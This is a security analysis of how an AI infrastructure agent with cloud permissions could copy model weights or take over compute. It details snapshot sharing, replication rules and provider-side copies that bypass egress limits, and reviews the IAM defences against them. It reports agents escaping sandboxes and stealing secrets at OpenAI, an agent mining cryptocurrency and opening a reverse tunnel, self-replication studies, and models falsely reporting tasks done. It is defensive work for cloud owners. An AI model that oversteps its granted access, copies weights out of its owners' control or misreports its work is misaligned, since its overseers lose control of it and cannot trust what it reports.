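The evidence that the attacker used a language model is circumstantial but fairly strong. The attacker's code was long, carefully commented and produced very quickly, and one session was named "claude-session". The attacker also tried to enter accounts whose numbers were just ascending or descending digits, though people paste placeholder numbers too. The training script linked to a nonexistent code repository, supposedly Anthropic's, and inventing a repository is a typical language-model error.

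The attack shows how little time an owner has to respond. If a member of staff had read an alarm after 15 minutes, the attacker would already have been an administrator, and the company's agent can make calls at least as fast as the attacker did. The attack doesn't show that an agent would do the same unprompted.

The agent is in one respect better placed than this attacker was at the start, because it can already launch machines of any type and read every bucket. Its leftover permission lets it create functions but not change existing ones, though owners often grant both permissions together.

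### Default identities on Vertex AI and AgentCore

The company might move its agent from a developer's computer to a service built to host agents. The agent then runs under whatever identity the service assigns. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, have repeatedly found such identities too powerful.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) describes two faults in Vertex AI, which Google has since fixed. With only the permission to create a custom training job, the researchers could run code under a Google-managed identity that could read and write all the project's storage buckets and read its database tables. They also found that a malicious model, once someone deployed it, could copy the other deployed models in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models (the extra weights that fine-tuning produces). Google's console had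 disabled the export button for those models, but the files were still readable in storage.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) found a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. By default, a deployed agent ran under an identity that could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. A customer-service agent could therefore have read any model weights the company kept in the same project.

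Google has since changed the deployment process and documented which identities Vertex AI uses, and it advises customers to give each agent its own service account. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Builder release notes* record that agent identity credentials became secured by default on 12 December 2025, before Unit 42 published. Owners still need to check which identity each deployed agent has. XM Cyber, another security company, reported two related ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over Google-managed identities in Vertex AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and left the defaults in place.

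Another flaw in Vertex AI could be exploited without excessive permissions. Unit 42 found that Google's software library for the service could upload a customer's model to an outsider's storage bucket because it did not check who owned the default bucket. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0 on 15 April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Customers run their own copies of the library, so every notebook and build system that uses it needs the update. Specifying a company-controlled bucket for each upload is a sensible precaution even after updating.

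Unit 42 examined the starter toolkit for AWS's AgentCore, which automatically creates a role for each new agent. The role's permissions covered the whole account, so an agent could read or alter every other agent's stored conversations, run any of those agents, and download any container image, including images unrelated to agents. If the company had packed its model inside an image, the agent could have downloaded the weights too. The role could also use every code interpreter in the account. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could act through an interpreter that had more, much as the intruder acted through a function.

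Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". The warning describes the risk correctly but leaves customers to limit it. Unit 42 reports no change to the roles.

Researchers ran these tests in their own environments, and none of the tests shows how often attackers or agents have used the same routes. They do show that when an owner moves an agent to a managed platform, the permissions the owner wrote for it may no longer determine what it can do.

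### Remedies, and what they cost

The simplest remedy for the company's agent is to remove both leftover permissions, since it needs neither to resize and back up a cluster. The company should also add other limits, because the agent might act through another identity in the account. The company presumably also has a team that trains models and cannot work without these services.

**An SCP can allow only named services** and block all others. In the test account, this would have closed most of AMBERSQUID's routes at once, including those through services the company has never heard of. However, teams that try new things would need an administrator's approval for each additional service, and a service may fail because it relies on another that is not on the list. The protection is also not quite complete, because SCPs do not restrict service-linked roles.

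The same kind of rule can name the hosted models that accounts may call, and AWS provides an example. Teams then have to wait for approval before they can use a newly released model. Brucato and Clark also advise owners to turn on logging of model calls. These logs contain whatever staff put into their prompts, so the company has to protect the logs.

**Each service needs its own machine-type conditions.** The condition that limits EC2 types does not apply to SageMaker, which has its own. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI identity-based policy examples* includes a policy that restricts training and tuning jobs to one family of machines without accelerators. Notebooks and endpoints need separate rules, such as those in AWS's *Governance and control* and AWS Labs' *Endpoint Instance Constraint Policy*.

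Some actions cannot have such a rule. AWS lists no machine-type condition for AutoML jobs (which search for a good model automatically), model-customisation jobs, or adding machines in batches to an existing HyperPod cluster (SageMaker's large training clusters). The owner has to allow or deny each of these actions entirely, so a rule meant to restrict GPUs may also stop a team from using AutoML.

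AWS's example policy for training jobs grants permission when the machine type matches. This restricts nothing if the agent's role has another policy that allows all SageMaker actions, as a role inherited from a developer may well have. In that case, the owner should deny every other machine type instead. AWS's example for confining jobs to one subnet also checks that the request names a subnet, because the matching rule alone would accept a request that named none.

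Other SageMaker conditions can limit running time, require a job to run without network access, or deny notebooks root access and direct internet access. These restrictions interfere with ordinary work. A job that downloads a software library when it starts will fail without a network, and data scientists who cannot install packages will need someone to maintain a notebook image for them. Running jobs in the company's own network is less restrictive, since the owner can log the traffic without blocking all of it.

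**A team can restrict the roles that jobs may use.** The previous section's rule lets the agent pass only the cluster role, and only to EC2, so it also stops the agent from creating a function or training job with a powerful role. A team that trains models needs a wider rule that allows one role for each kind of job. Each role gives access only to that job's data and replaces the default SageMaker policy. On Vertex AI and AgentCore, the equivalent is a custom identity for each agent. Somebody has to write these roles and widen them when a project changes, and until then researchers' jobs will fail with access-denied errors.

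Owners should be careful with AWS's sample permissions for people who use SageMaker through the console. The sample allows every SageMaker action and lets the user create roles, attach policies to them and pass any role to SageMaker. AWS describes the role-creation part as optional, but it would effectively give an agent administrator rights, because the agent could write the permissions for its own jobs.

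Roles already attached to functions and models need a separate review, because limits on PassRole don't affect them. Brucato and Clark recommend narrowing the functions' roles, and allowing code changes only on named functions and only by principals that deploy software. They also suggest saving each version of a function and fixing the version that production uses, so that new code does not take effect there until someone switches to it, which adds a step to every release. Fixing the version would have helped little against the intruder, who ran the altered function directly, whereas a narrower role would have made the altered code useless.

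Permissions are hardest to limit for the team that trains the company's model, because its jobs need both accelerators and access to the weights. Any machine-type rule or narrow role that allows a proper training run also allows one that misuses the same data. The company can give that team a separate account and let only the team's staff start jobs there. If an agent has to start them, a program like the broker can accept only reviewed job descriptions. Researchers would then wait for a review each time they changed the training code, which some teams do several times a day.

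## Copying model weights with storage and snapshot operations

An agent can copy the weights without running any code on them, by asking the storage service to make the copy. The company's agent already has most of the permissions for this from its backup work.

### Where the weights are

Companies usually keep the same model in several places, each with its own permissions.

| Place | Why the weights are there | Who can get them |
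|---|---|---|
| Object storage, such as S3 | It holds the master copy and the checkpoints (saved states of the model) from training | Anyone who may read the files or change the bucket's policy |
| Shared file systems | Many training machines read and write the same files | Any machine that can connect to the file system, and anyone who may restore its backups |
| Disks of serving machines | A machine starts faster if the weights are already on its disk | Anyone who controls the machine or may copy its disk |
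| Container images | A team packs a smaller model together with its software | Anyone who may download the image |
| Model registries, which list a company's models and their versions | Staff need to find the right version | Some registries hold the files; SageMaker's points to files in S3, so a reader also needs access to those |

Object storage can hold even very large models. S3 raised its limit for a single file from 5 TB to 50 TB in December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB* (2025). The company's 1 TB file would have fit under the old limit too.

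Every backup of the bucket or the disks is a further copy that needs its own rules.

### Copying, sending and sharing

An agent with storage permissions can copy the weights within the account, copy them to another region or account, or leave them in place and give an outsider read access. All three operations also have ordinary uses.

| Operation | Permissions on AWS | Routine task | What a misuse leaves behind |
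|---|---|---|---|
| Copy inside the account | CreateSnapshot and CreateVolume for disks; reading and writing files for S3 | Backups, and realistic data for a test environment | An extra snapshot, disk or file, and a storage charge. CloudTrail records new snapshots and disks, but by default not the copying of single files |
| Send a copy elsewhere | CopySnapshot for disks; writing to a bucket elsewhere, or PutReplicationConfiguration, for S3 | Keeping a spare copy in case a region fails | A snapshot or file in the other place, transfer charges, and perhaps a replication rule that is still running |
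| Open the original to an outsider | ModifySnapshotAttribute for snapshots; PutBucketPolicy for buckets | Giving data to a partner or to the company's own backup account | A changed access policy, and a record of the change. The outsider's copy is in an account the company can't search |

A copy that stays inside the account can still get round the protection on the original. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, warns in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, that an attacker may create a snapshot to bypass restrictions on an existing machine. The snapshot entry is part of a wider one, reprinted by AWS as *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2019), that also covers creating, deleting and altering machines. The company could refuse every login to its serving machines and still lose the weights this way, because a new disk made from a snapshot doesn't inherit the old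 machine's login rules.

Users can now copy a disk without taking a snapshot. AWS's *Amazon EBS now supports Volume Clones for instant volume copies* (2025) announced a way to copy a disk within one Availability Zone, which is a group of data centres inside a region. AWS intends clones for test and development environments, and an infrastructure agent may well have a good reason to create them. An owner who restricts or monitors snapshots therefore has to do the same for clones.

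MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) recommends linking several events to tell a backup from a theft. A snapshot is suspicious if a new or unexpected identity made it, if it copies a sensitive disk without a prior approved change, or if someone immediately connects the result to an unauthorised machine. Checking for unexpected identities is little use against the company's agent, because it makes snapshots every day. Checking the source disk works much better, because resizing and backing up the test cluster never requires a snapshot of a serving machine.

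The same distinction helps with copies that leave the region. Since April 2025, owners have been able to control which source snapshots an identity may copy and under what conditions, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS now supports additional resource-level permissions for copying EBS snapshots* (2025). The company can use this to let the agent copy only the test cluster's backups.

The agent can copy files in S3 directly to another account if the owner of the receiving bucket allows it. Permission to write to "all buckets" includes other companies' buckets. The agent's permission was meant to cover every bucket in the company's own account, so the company should check that the policy lists those buckets by name, which excludes all others.

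A replication rule is a bucket setting, so S3 keeps applying it to new files after the session that created it has ended. A rule pointing at an outside account would copy each new version of the model there as the training team saved it. The company's agent isn't allowed to change bucket settings, but an agent with permission for every S3 action would be.

According to AWS's support instructions, the owner of a disk can make it available to another account by sharing a snapshot, along with the snapshot's encryption key if it has one. The receiving account then makes the copy. The agent therefore changes only access permissions, and an outsider does the copying. The company can prevent further copies by withdrawing the share, but this does not delete any that the outsider has already made.

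In September 2026, AWS began allowing disks to be cloned across accounts (AWS, *Amazon EBS Volume Clones now supports copying volumes across accounts*, 2026). The owner shares the disk through Resource Access Manager, a service for sharing resources between accounts. The receiving account then accepts the share and clones the disk in the same Availability Zone, without a snapshot. The company's agent has permission to share snapshots. Sharing disks requires a separate permission, so the company has to check both.

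AWS charges the copying fee to the receiving account, so the copy would not appear on the company's bill. CloudTrail would record the disk, the receiving account and the time in an event called SharedVolumeCopyInitiated, but only once the copying had started. AWS does not allow sharing of disks encrypted with its default key, and the recipient cannot use a disk encrypted with the company's own key unless the company shares the key too.

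The other providers have equivalents. On Google Cloud, the permissions to watch are those that set the access policy of a bucket or snapshot, such as storage.buckets.setIamPolicy. On Azure, someone can create a shared access signature, a web address that lets anyone who has it read the data until the address expires.

### Who moves the data

All these operations are hard to stop with network controls because the provider moves the data. If a program downloads the weight file and uploads it somewhere else, the whole terabyte passes through the program's own connection, where a firewall or gateway can measure it. If the agent instead asks AWS to make the copy, it sends only the names of the source and destination, and AWS copies the data between its own storage systems. The company's outbound gateway carries a few kilobytes at most, and nothing if the agent runs outside the company's network.

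The time for a copy is its size divided by the rate of transfer. For the company's file of 10¹² bytes, a gateway capped at 10 MB/s gives

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A machine with a 100 Gbit/s connection can send 12.5 GB per second, so it needs 80 seconds to send 1 TB if the storage at both ends keeps up. Provider-side copies fall between these two figures.

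| Route for 1 TB | Rate | Time | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the capped gateway | 10 MB/s | 28 hours | The whole file |
| From a machine with a 100 Gbit/s link | 12.5 GB/s | 80 seconds | The whole file |
| Snapshot copy with a requested finishing time | Up to 500 MiB/s | 32 minutes at full speed | One request |
| S3 copy between London and Virginia | At least 1.1 GB/s in AWS's test | Under 15 minutes | About 200 requests |
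| Sharing a snapshot with an outsider | Depends on the outsider | The access changes almost at once | One request |

The snapshot figures come from AWS's *Time-based copies for Amazon EBS snapshots and EBS-backed AMIs*. Customers can pay for a copy to finish within a set time, chosen in 15-minute steps. The shortest time they can request for 1 TB is 45 minutes, which costs about $17 on top of storage and transfer charges. By default, AWS limits the combined speed of these copies between two regions to 2,000 MiB/s. If the weights were spread over several disks, they could be copied in parallel in 15 minutes, the shortest time AWS offers.

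AWS sets these limits to manage its capacity, and they don't effectively slow theft. The company cannot adjust AWS's limit on a single copy, and a copy that takes 45 minutes would still finish before most companies responded to an alarm. It would be more useful for the company to monitor the number of bytes copied between each pair of regions, which AWS records for the same feature. A sudden extra terabyte would show up there even though it never crossed the gateway.

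S3 needs more requests because it limits a single copy operation to 5 GB, according to AWS's *Copying an object using multipart upload*. A larger file has to be copied in parts, and AWS's *UploadPartCopy* explains that each part can take its data from a file already in S3. At 5 GB a part, the company's file needs about 200 requests, plus one to open the upload and one to finish it. An agent can send these in seconds. The requests make an obvious pattern in the log, but only if the company has paid for logging of individual file operations.

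The S3 speed in the table is a lower bound. In a blog post about copying large files, AWS used a serverless function that had to finish within 15 minutes. Under ideal conditions, the function copied a 1 TB file between the two regions in that time, and 2 TB within one region. AWS's *Copying objects using S3 Batch Operations* describes another service, which copies files in bulk, including to a different account. When AWS wrote the blog post, that service could copy only files up to 5 GB, so it could not copy the company's single file, but it could copy a model stored as many smaller files.

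MITRE ATT&CK's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) warns that defenders who monitor for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers to another account at the same provider. These transfers can avoid external network connections by using the provider's own APIs and internal addresses.

The entry names only a few of the real cases. It refers to incidents in which intruders backed up cloud machines and transferred the backups to separate accounts. It also lists three groups of human attackers. One of them, Storm-0501, copied a victim's data to its own infrastructure using AzCopy, Microsoft's tool for copying Azure storage. The other two, INC Ransom and RedCurl, used tools for Mega, an outside file-storage service, and a well-placed gateway could have measured that traffic.

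The entry's remedies include filtering network traffic, restricting how services share data, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. Filtering helps when a machine sends the data itself, but the company has to rely on the other two when AWS makes the copy.

### What outbound bandwidth limits cover

Model weights are large files, so limiting outbound bandwidth makes them slower to steal. In May 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model, it announced more than 100 security controls for its weights. Most were established practice elsewhere, but it highlighted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. Security systems can block a transfer when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would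 find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how quickly the owner reacts. If *r* is the permitted rate, *T* the time until someone blocks the transfer and *W* the size of the weights, the share that escapes is

r × T ÷ W

At the company's limit of 10 MB/s, an agent can copy out 288 GB, or 29% of the file, in the eight hours before the company responds. A partial set of weights generally won't run, so the limit works in this case. At 100 MB/s, the agent could copy the whole file in under three hours. It could copy a 100 GB model in the same time at 10 MB/s, and companies often keep compressed versions of a large model because they are cheaper to serve. The company should therefore base the limit on the smallest version it wants to protect.

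A low limit also obstructs legitimate traffic, so the owner has to know what that traffic is before setting one. Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems to put the controls in place, and found that this improved its ability to detect and respond to problems.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report no longer calls the controls "preliminary". It describes them as network-level restrictions that make taking multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Neither the announcement nor the report's description gives the permitted rate. The controls were still on Anthropic's list in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls listed there, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps.

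These limits work at the network level, so they cover downloads and uploads by machines inside the protected environment, but not copies that the cloud provider makes between its own storage systems. Anthropic has a separate control for those copies, which uses the cloud's own policies to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter.

Giving an outsider access to the original doesn't write data anywhere, so a rule about where data may go may not cover it either. A third item on the list probably does: Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations. It presents this as a defence against stolen credentials, but a similar rule on a bucket would also block an outsider to whom an agent had given access. The company needs all three controls, but its gateway provides only the first.

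Anthropic also says these protections are meant for attackers who don't work for a state and for unsophisticated insiders. They exclude sophisticated insiders, including anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The company's agent has that kind of access through its role. If the company adopted Anthropic's list unchanged, it would be relying on measures that Anthropic doesn't claim would stop someone in the agent's position.

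Complete isolation would go further than a speed limit. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and had studied what air-gapped operation, with no connection to outside networks, would require. It used the prototypes mostly to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and did not focus on physical security to match. Anthropic now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future and aims to harden its systems more widely by July 2027. For the example company, isolating the serving machines would stop them from sending the weights out, but anyone who could still call AWS's management APIs could copy the machines' disks.

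### The RAND security levels

Much of the current debate about protecting weights uses a framework from the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels and matched them to attackers of increasing ability, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

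RAND has since applied the same method to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model that would help a competitor build a similar one. In that report, RAND identifies 44 kinds of attack and again proposes five security levels. It considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed, for instance in what staff know.

Developers have moved more slowly towards the higher security levels. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026, it turned Security Level 4, the second highest, into a recommendation for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that some of its former commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, but it did not weaken its existing protections. In August it acknowledged that no leading developer, itself included, could yet withstand state attackers with previously unknown exploits,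 according to ai.rud.is.

The levels rank defences by the resources an attacker would need, which is sensible for planning against thieves but less informative about an agent that already has permission. Sharing a snapshot takes one request and no skill, so the company's agent could do it no matter how many resources an outsider would need to break in.

### What a copy needs before it can run

Using a copy of the weights also requires the model's configuration, its tokeniser (which converts text into the numbers the model works with), and software that can run a model of that design. Public software can run the common designs, but an unusual one may require the company's own code. If the files are encrypted, whoever holds the copy also needs permission to use the key.

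If a serving machine's disk contains everything the machine uses to serve the model, a snapshot of that disk is more dangerous than the file in S3, which may contain only the weights.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a model of this size, because the weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory for the model to run at a useful speed. The p5.48xlarge, the machine type that the intruder of November 2025 failed to launch, has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. The company's model would need two of these machines with a fast connection between them, though some newer types have enough memory in a single machine.

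An agent that keeps its copy inside the company's account has to get this hardware there, which the company can prevent by limiting machine types and roles. Those limits don't affect a copy in someone else's account. Whoever controls that account can wait for machines to become available or rent them from another provider, and storing the files until then costs little. The copy would still be useless if it were encrypted with a key that the company never shared.

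## What agents have done with cloud access

Few published cases show an agent making cloud management calls that its owner did not want. The clearest case happened inside OpenAI on 19 July 2026, and the company described it in a technical report the following month.

### OpenAI's own cloud

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in isolated containers with tools such as a command shell, and got software packages from Artifactory, a repository OpenAI hosted. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and their tasks did not involve OpenAI's cloud account. But some agents escaped through flaws in OpenAI's software and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

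On 19 July, about a week after that intrusion, agents became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. The cluster used Kubernetes, which is software that manages containers across many machines. The agents also obtained tokens for the cloud's identity service and for its secrets service, which stores passwords and keys. OpenAI reports these results:

- The agents created public load balancers, which take in internet traffic and pass it to the machines behind them. This could have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal research systems.
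- They listed and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- They attached a cloned disk from one of the cluster's machines to a container they had created. OpenAI does not say how the agents got the clone or what it held.

Creating a load balancer is an ordinary control-plane action, and the agents' stolen credentials allowed it, so they didn't need to exploit another software flaw. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. The same rule would have stopped this step if it had been in place a day earlier and the agents could not have used the stolen credentials to change it.

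Control-plane activity also triggered an alert at 12:03 UTC, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls by roles that belonged to Artifactory. Artifactory is a package repository and rarely needs to make such calls, so they were easy to tell apart from its normal activity.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43 and the cloned disk was mounted shortly after 16:35. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That was long enough to complete the 45-minute snapshot copy of the example company's weights seven times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that an alert on 27 June had already led staff to agents misusing Artifactory during an ExploitGym evaluation, and that staff had decided to let the run continue.

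OpenAI has since set a faster target. Software that reads the models' written reasoning should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the alert. That still allows up to an hour between the finding and the pause, which is longer than the snapshot copy took.

OpenAI also had to contain the internal research model that had driven most of the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used this family of models and locked down their weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. Although OpenAI was looking for its own copies, it took several days to find one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. It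 shut that checkpoint down on 29 July. OpenAI does not report that any agent read or copied model weights.

OpenAI thinks the agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings when the intended tools did not work. If OpenAI is right, the incident was a case of specification gaming, and the agents had no separate goal of acquiring servers. The timeline fits this explanation, since at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, agents captured the secret value needed to solve one of the challenges.

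Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and likewise found agents trying to cheat the scoring. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was outside the investigation's scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of 19 July.

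The agents in the evaluation ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives to customers. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with OpenAI's production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and production system prompt (its standing instructions). OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs. It also tested a second model that reviews risky tool calls. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it was given.

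A 100-fold reduction is large, and a good system prompt takes an owner little effort to write, but a large group could still include some agents that ignore it. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and one in a hundred of those would be seven. Agents in OpenAI's environment also shared credentials with one another, so a single agent that ignored its instructions could have given credentials to the rest.

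### ROME and the GPUs it already had

An agent can also take over computing power without creating new cloud resources. *Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming tasks. ROME could call tools and run code in a sandbox on Alibaba's cloud.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers. Some of it probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was calling tools and running code.

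Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in. No one had prompted it to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

The paper reports no control-plane action. The team had already provisioned the GPUs, so limits on creating resources, such as launch permissions, quotas or machine-type rules, would not have prevented the mining. The bill is also a poor way to detect it, because a rented GPU costs the same per hour whatever it computes. The extra cost comes later, when training takes longer than planned. An owner has to catch this kind of misuse on the machine or its network. The firewall caught it here because mining software normally has to communicate with systems outside the network.

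Wang and colleagues describe the mining in only two paragraphs of a long paper about training methods. They do not say how often it happened or how long it lasted, and they include no logs. It is also unclear which model did the mining, and it may not have been ROME. The researchers say they encountered the problem while collecting example runs, when they were using several language models, but they attribute it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

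A commenter on *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that a reverse tunnel is nearly useless to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an outsider who wants to get in. The matching times fit both explanations, because an agent that installed such a package would also have been running code at that moment. Wang and colleagues say the logs showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic, but this also fits both explanations.

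Press reports gave a motive that does not appear in the paper. The Block reported in *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use and quotes none of the agent's reasoning. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from The Block or from Axios, which covered the incident in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. ROME is therefore weak evidence about what agents want, but it is better evidence that controls on creating resources leave existing GPUs exposed, which is true even if an outsider's package did the mining.

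### Copies made with default permissions

The example company's agent would not need to break in, because its permissions already cover most of what it might misuse. The closest published tests of that situation took place in Kubernetes clusters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave agents realistic operations tasks and tested whether they would copy themselves, without being asked, when they noticed heavy load or a shortage of resources.

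*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run of such a test. The agent checked the health and load of its service, looked up in Kubernetes how many copies of itself there should be, replicated and finished the task. It used only its default privileges, and nobody intervened. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under this kind of pressure.

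The result does not show that the models wanted to survive or spread. Adding copies of a program is a normal response to heavy load, and the company wants its agent to do much the same for the test cluster. In another run, an agent replicated but failed the task because it misread its situation and created a separate deployment of itself instead of enlarging the existing one. An owner could end up with extra agents through a similar mistake.

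These agents used the cluster's own management interface, which is separate from the cloud provider's. A cloud rule against launching machines does not stop an agent from starting a container on a machine that is already running, so the owner has to limit permissions inside the cluster too.

### RepliBench and its successors

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute released *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the skills an agent would need to spread across the internet without help. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test an agent's ability to obtain money or computing power, get model weights out of a protected environment, install a copy on new machines, and keep it running there for a long time.

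Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

The tasks ran in a sandbox and used simulated cloud providers where possible, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement. Each task tested one skill, so the scores do not show how often a model could complete the whole sequence. Some scores may also be too low, because models sometimes noticed the simulation and refused to continue, or reported a task as finished when they had done nothing.

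An infrastructure agent doesn't face all of these obstacles, because its owner has already opened an account, passed the identity check and provided the money. Persistence is also easier, because the machines it launches keep running after its session ends. RepliBench's strong results on obtaining compute are therefore more relevant to such an agent than the weak results on persistence.

The UK AI Security Institute continued to run 11 of the 20 evaluations on newer models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models still did well at obtaining compute and money, and less well at installing copies and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.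 The report covers models released up to October 2025, and later models improved quickly at the steps that earlier ones had struggled with.

### Palisade's replication study

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested the full sequence by telling each agent to break into another machine through a vulnerable web application, find login details there and install a copy of a language model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model.

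| Model that did the copying | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
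| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues found that models refused inconsistently and that describing the task as a security exercise could prevent refusals.

The study tested hacking rather than the use of granted permissions. The agents logged in to an existing machine with stolen credentials and made no calls to a cloud provider's management APIs. Each target had a single, easy vulnerability and no defences, and already had the necessary GPUs. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the models had been told to replicate and called the steps fairly standard for an intrusion.

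An agent with permissions would start roughly where these agents were after the break-in, so the later steps are still informative about it. All three Claude models gained full control of the target in nearly every run. From there, Opus 4 produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37 and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35. Almost all of the improvement over nine months was therefore in moving and installing the model. Once an agent has access to the weights and a suitable machine, an owner can no longer count on it failing at that stage.

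Air and colleagues also let each copy of one model go on to make another. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened, though the researchers had supplied the machines and told each copy where to find the next target.

One expert told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. That objection is reasonable for this study, where the agents usually sent about 119 GB over a network connection. It applies much less to copies the cloud provider makes itself, which bypass the company's gateway.

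### Whether an agent has copied its own weights through cloud APIs

No public case shows an agent doing this. The nearest ones each lack at least one part of it.

| Case | Had someone asked for it? | What the agent copied or took over | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No | Secrets and a cloned disk, with no report of weights | Stolen credentials for the cloud and cluster |
| ROME | No | GPUs that were already running | Code on the training servers |
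| Kubernetes tests | No | More running copies of the agent | The cluster's API, with default privileges |
| Palisade, Qwen models | Yes | Their own weights | Logins to hacked machines |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT models | Yes | A Qwen model's weights | Logins to hacked machines |

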